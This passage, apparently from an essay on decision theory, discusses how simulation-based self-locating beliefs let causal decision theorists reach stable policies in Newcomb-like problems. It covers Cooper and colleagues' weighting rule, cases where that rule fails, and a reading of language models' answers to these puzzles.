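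Ordinary CDT tells Dorothea to defect. With these beliefs, three policies are stable.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value | |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | The best policy |
| 0 | 2.08 | What ordinary CDT recommends |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | The worst policy |

The new beliefs thus allow a causal decision theorist to follow the best policy, but they don't guarantee that she will. As in the absent-minded driver's case, an agent who starts with a bad policy may find no reason to change it.

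This exact method works only if some fixed number of simulated choices could produce the other party's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible when one can write the behaviour as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. Suppose a predictor fills a box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the player's probability of taking one box. The predictor always fills it for a player who decides by a fair coin, and never for one who is certain what she will do. No number of simulations can produce this behaviour. If the player tosses a coin, all the simulations might take both boxes. The predictor would then have to leave the box empty, because simulations of a player who always takes both would give the same result.

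When an exact simulation is impossible, an approximation may be enough. If the other party's behaviour changes continuously with the agent's policy, models with enough simulations can match it as closely as one likes. Each model has a best policy that is stable, and these policies approach the best policies in the original problem as the number of simulations grows. If the behaviour also changes smoothly (is differentiable), the agent needs only a model that is accurate for small departures from the policy she expects to follow, and the best policy is then itself stable.

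Cooper and colleagues also have a version without simulations, which they call generalised generalised thirding. It takes SIA's weight for each position s, the expected number of visits E[n], and multiplies it by a further weight, ρ, which reflects how strongly behaviour at that position responds to a small change in the agent's policy:

$$P(s)\propto \rho_s\times E[n_s]$$

The rule also describes how the agent's choice affects the behaviour at each position.

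In a second version of the twins' story, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time. Theodora cooperates on both occasions with the same overall probability as the drugged Dorothea, so on each occasion the probability is √(0.8p + 0.1). This isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it. The new rule can give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's two decisions a weight of 2. Dorothea's credence that she is herself is then 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. If she expects to cooperate, she values cooperating over defecting at

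$$\tfrac56\times 0.2\times 3-\tfrac16\times 2=\tfrac16$$

The 0.2 is how much cooperating raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times, if Dorothea is making one of Theodora's decisions. Always cooperating is therefore stable, and it is also the best policy.

This is less convincing as an account of what Dorothea should believe. Infinitely many sets of weights make the same policies stable. Adding a simulation that Theodora ignores, for instance, changes Dorothea's credence that she is real without changing what she should do. Someone who thinks beliefs should follow the evidence will want to know which credence is correct. Dorothea must also care only about the real Dorothea's sentence even when she thinks she is probably making Theodora's decision, so Carlsmith's objection about selfish agents still applies.

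### Two cases in which it fails

The method can fail when another party reacts abruptly to the agent's policy. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a demon gives an agent a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if there was any chance the agent would drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

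An agent who expects to follow that policy knows that the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, drinking it now would gain her 1. If she is part of the demon's prediction, her choice doesn't matter, because she expects the real agent to leave the wine alone. So as long as she gives some credence to being real, she has a causal reason to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every theory of self-locating belief that assigns some credence to being any exact copy of the agent that may exist, and none to situations that have no chance of arising.

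The other case adapts a bet from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, she should pick a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average. But if their random choices always match, any box she takes will be empty, so she should take neither.

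A causal decision theorist can't stick to refusing. Whatever she thinks the simulation does, at least one box has a 1/2 chance or better of holding the $3, so it is worth $1.50 or more to the real agent. If she is the simulation and expects the real agent to refuse, her choice makes no difference. So any credence in being real is enough to make her pay the dollar, even if she believes she might be the simulation.

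### One-boxers who follow causal decision theory

Neal takes one box for causal reasons, but a survey would record him as a thirder and a one-boxer, which seems to support the link between SIA and EDT.

In principle, the simulation argument could even create a correlation between thirding and one-boxing among people who all follow CDT. Suppose a causal decision theorist has credence c that the predictor runs one simulation, and otherwise thinks that her choice has no influence on the box. With the usual prizes, she takes one box if

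$$c>\tfrac{1}{1000}\ \text{ under SIA},\qquad c>\tfrac{2}{1001}\ \text{ under SSA}$$

Her anthropic rule therefore matters only if her credence is between about 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, and few people's credence is likely to be in that range. Rejecting the question of whether she is the simulation could have a larger effect. If dadadarren is right that a newly made copy has no defined probability of being the original, a player presumably has no defined probability of being the simulation either, and the argument can't begin. Double-halfers who hold this view would take both boxes, while thirders and Lewisian halfers could be persuaded to take one.

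The argument also suggests another reading of the language models' answers in the LessWrong post, which were one box, 1/3 and smoking. A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA and suspects that the predictor is simulating her would give all three answers. She would smoke because no simulation of her determines whether she gets cancer. The models' answers therefore fit Briggs's advice to causal decision theorists as well as they fit functional decision theory, and better than they fit textbook EDT.

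A version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor only reads the player's genes would help separate these views. A player who takes one box only because she might be the simulation should take both in this version, while a textbook evidential decision theorist should still take one.
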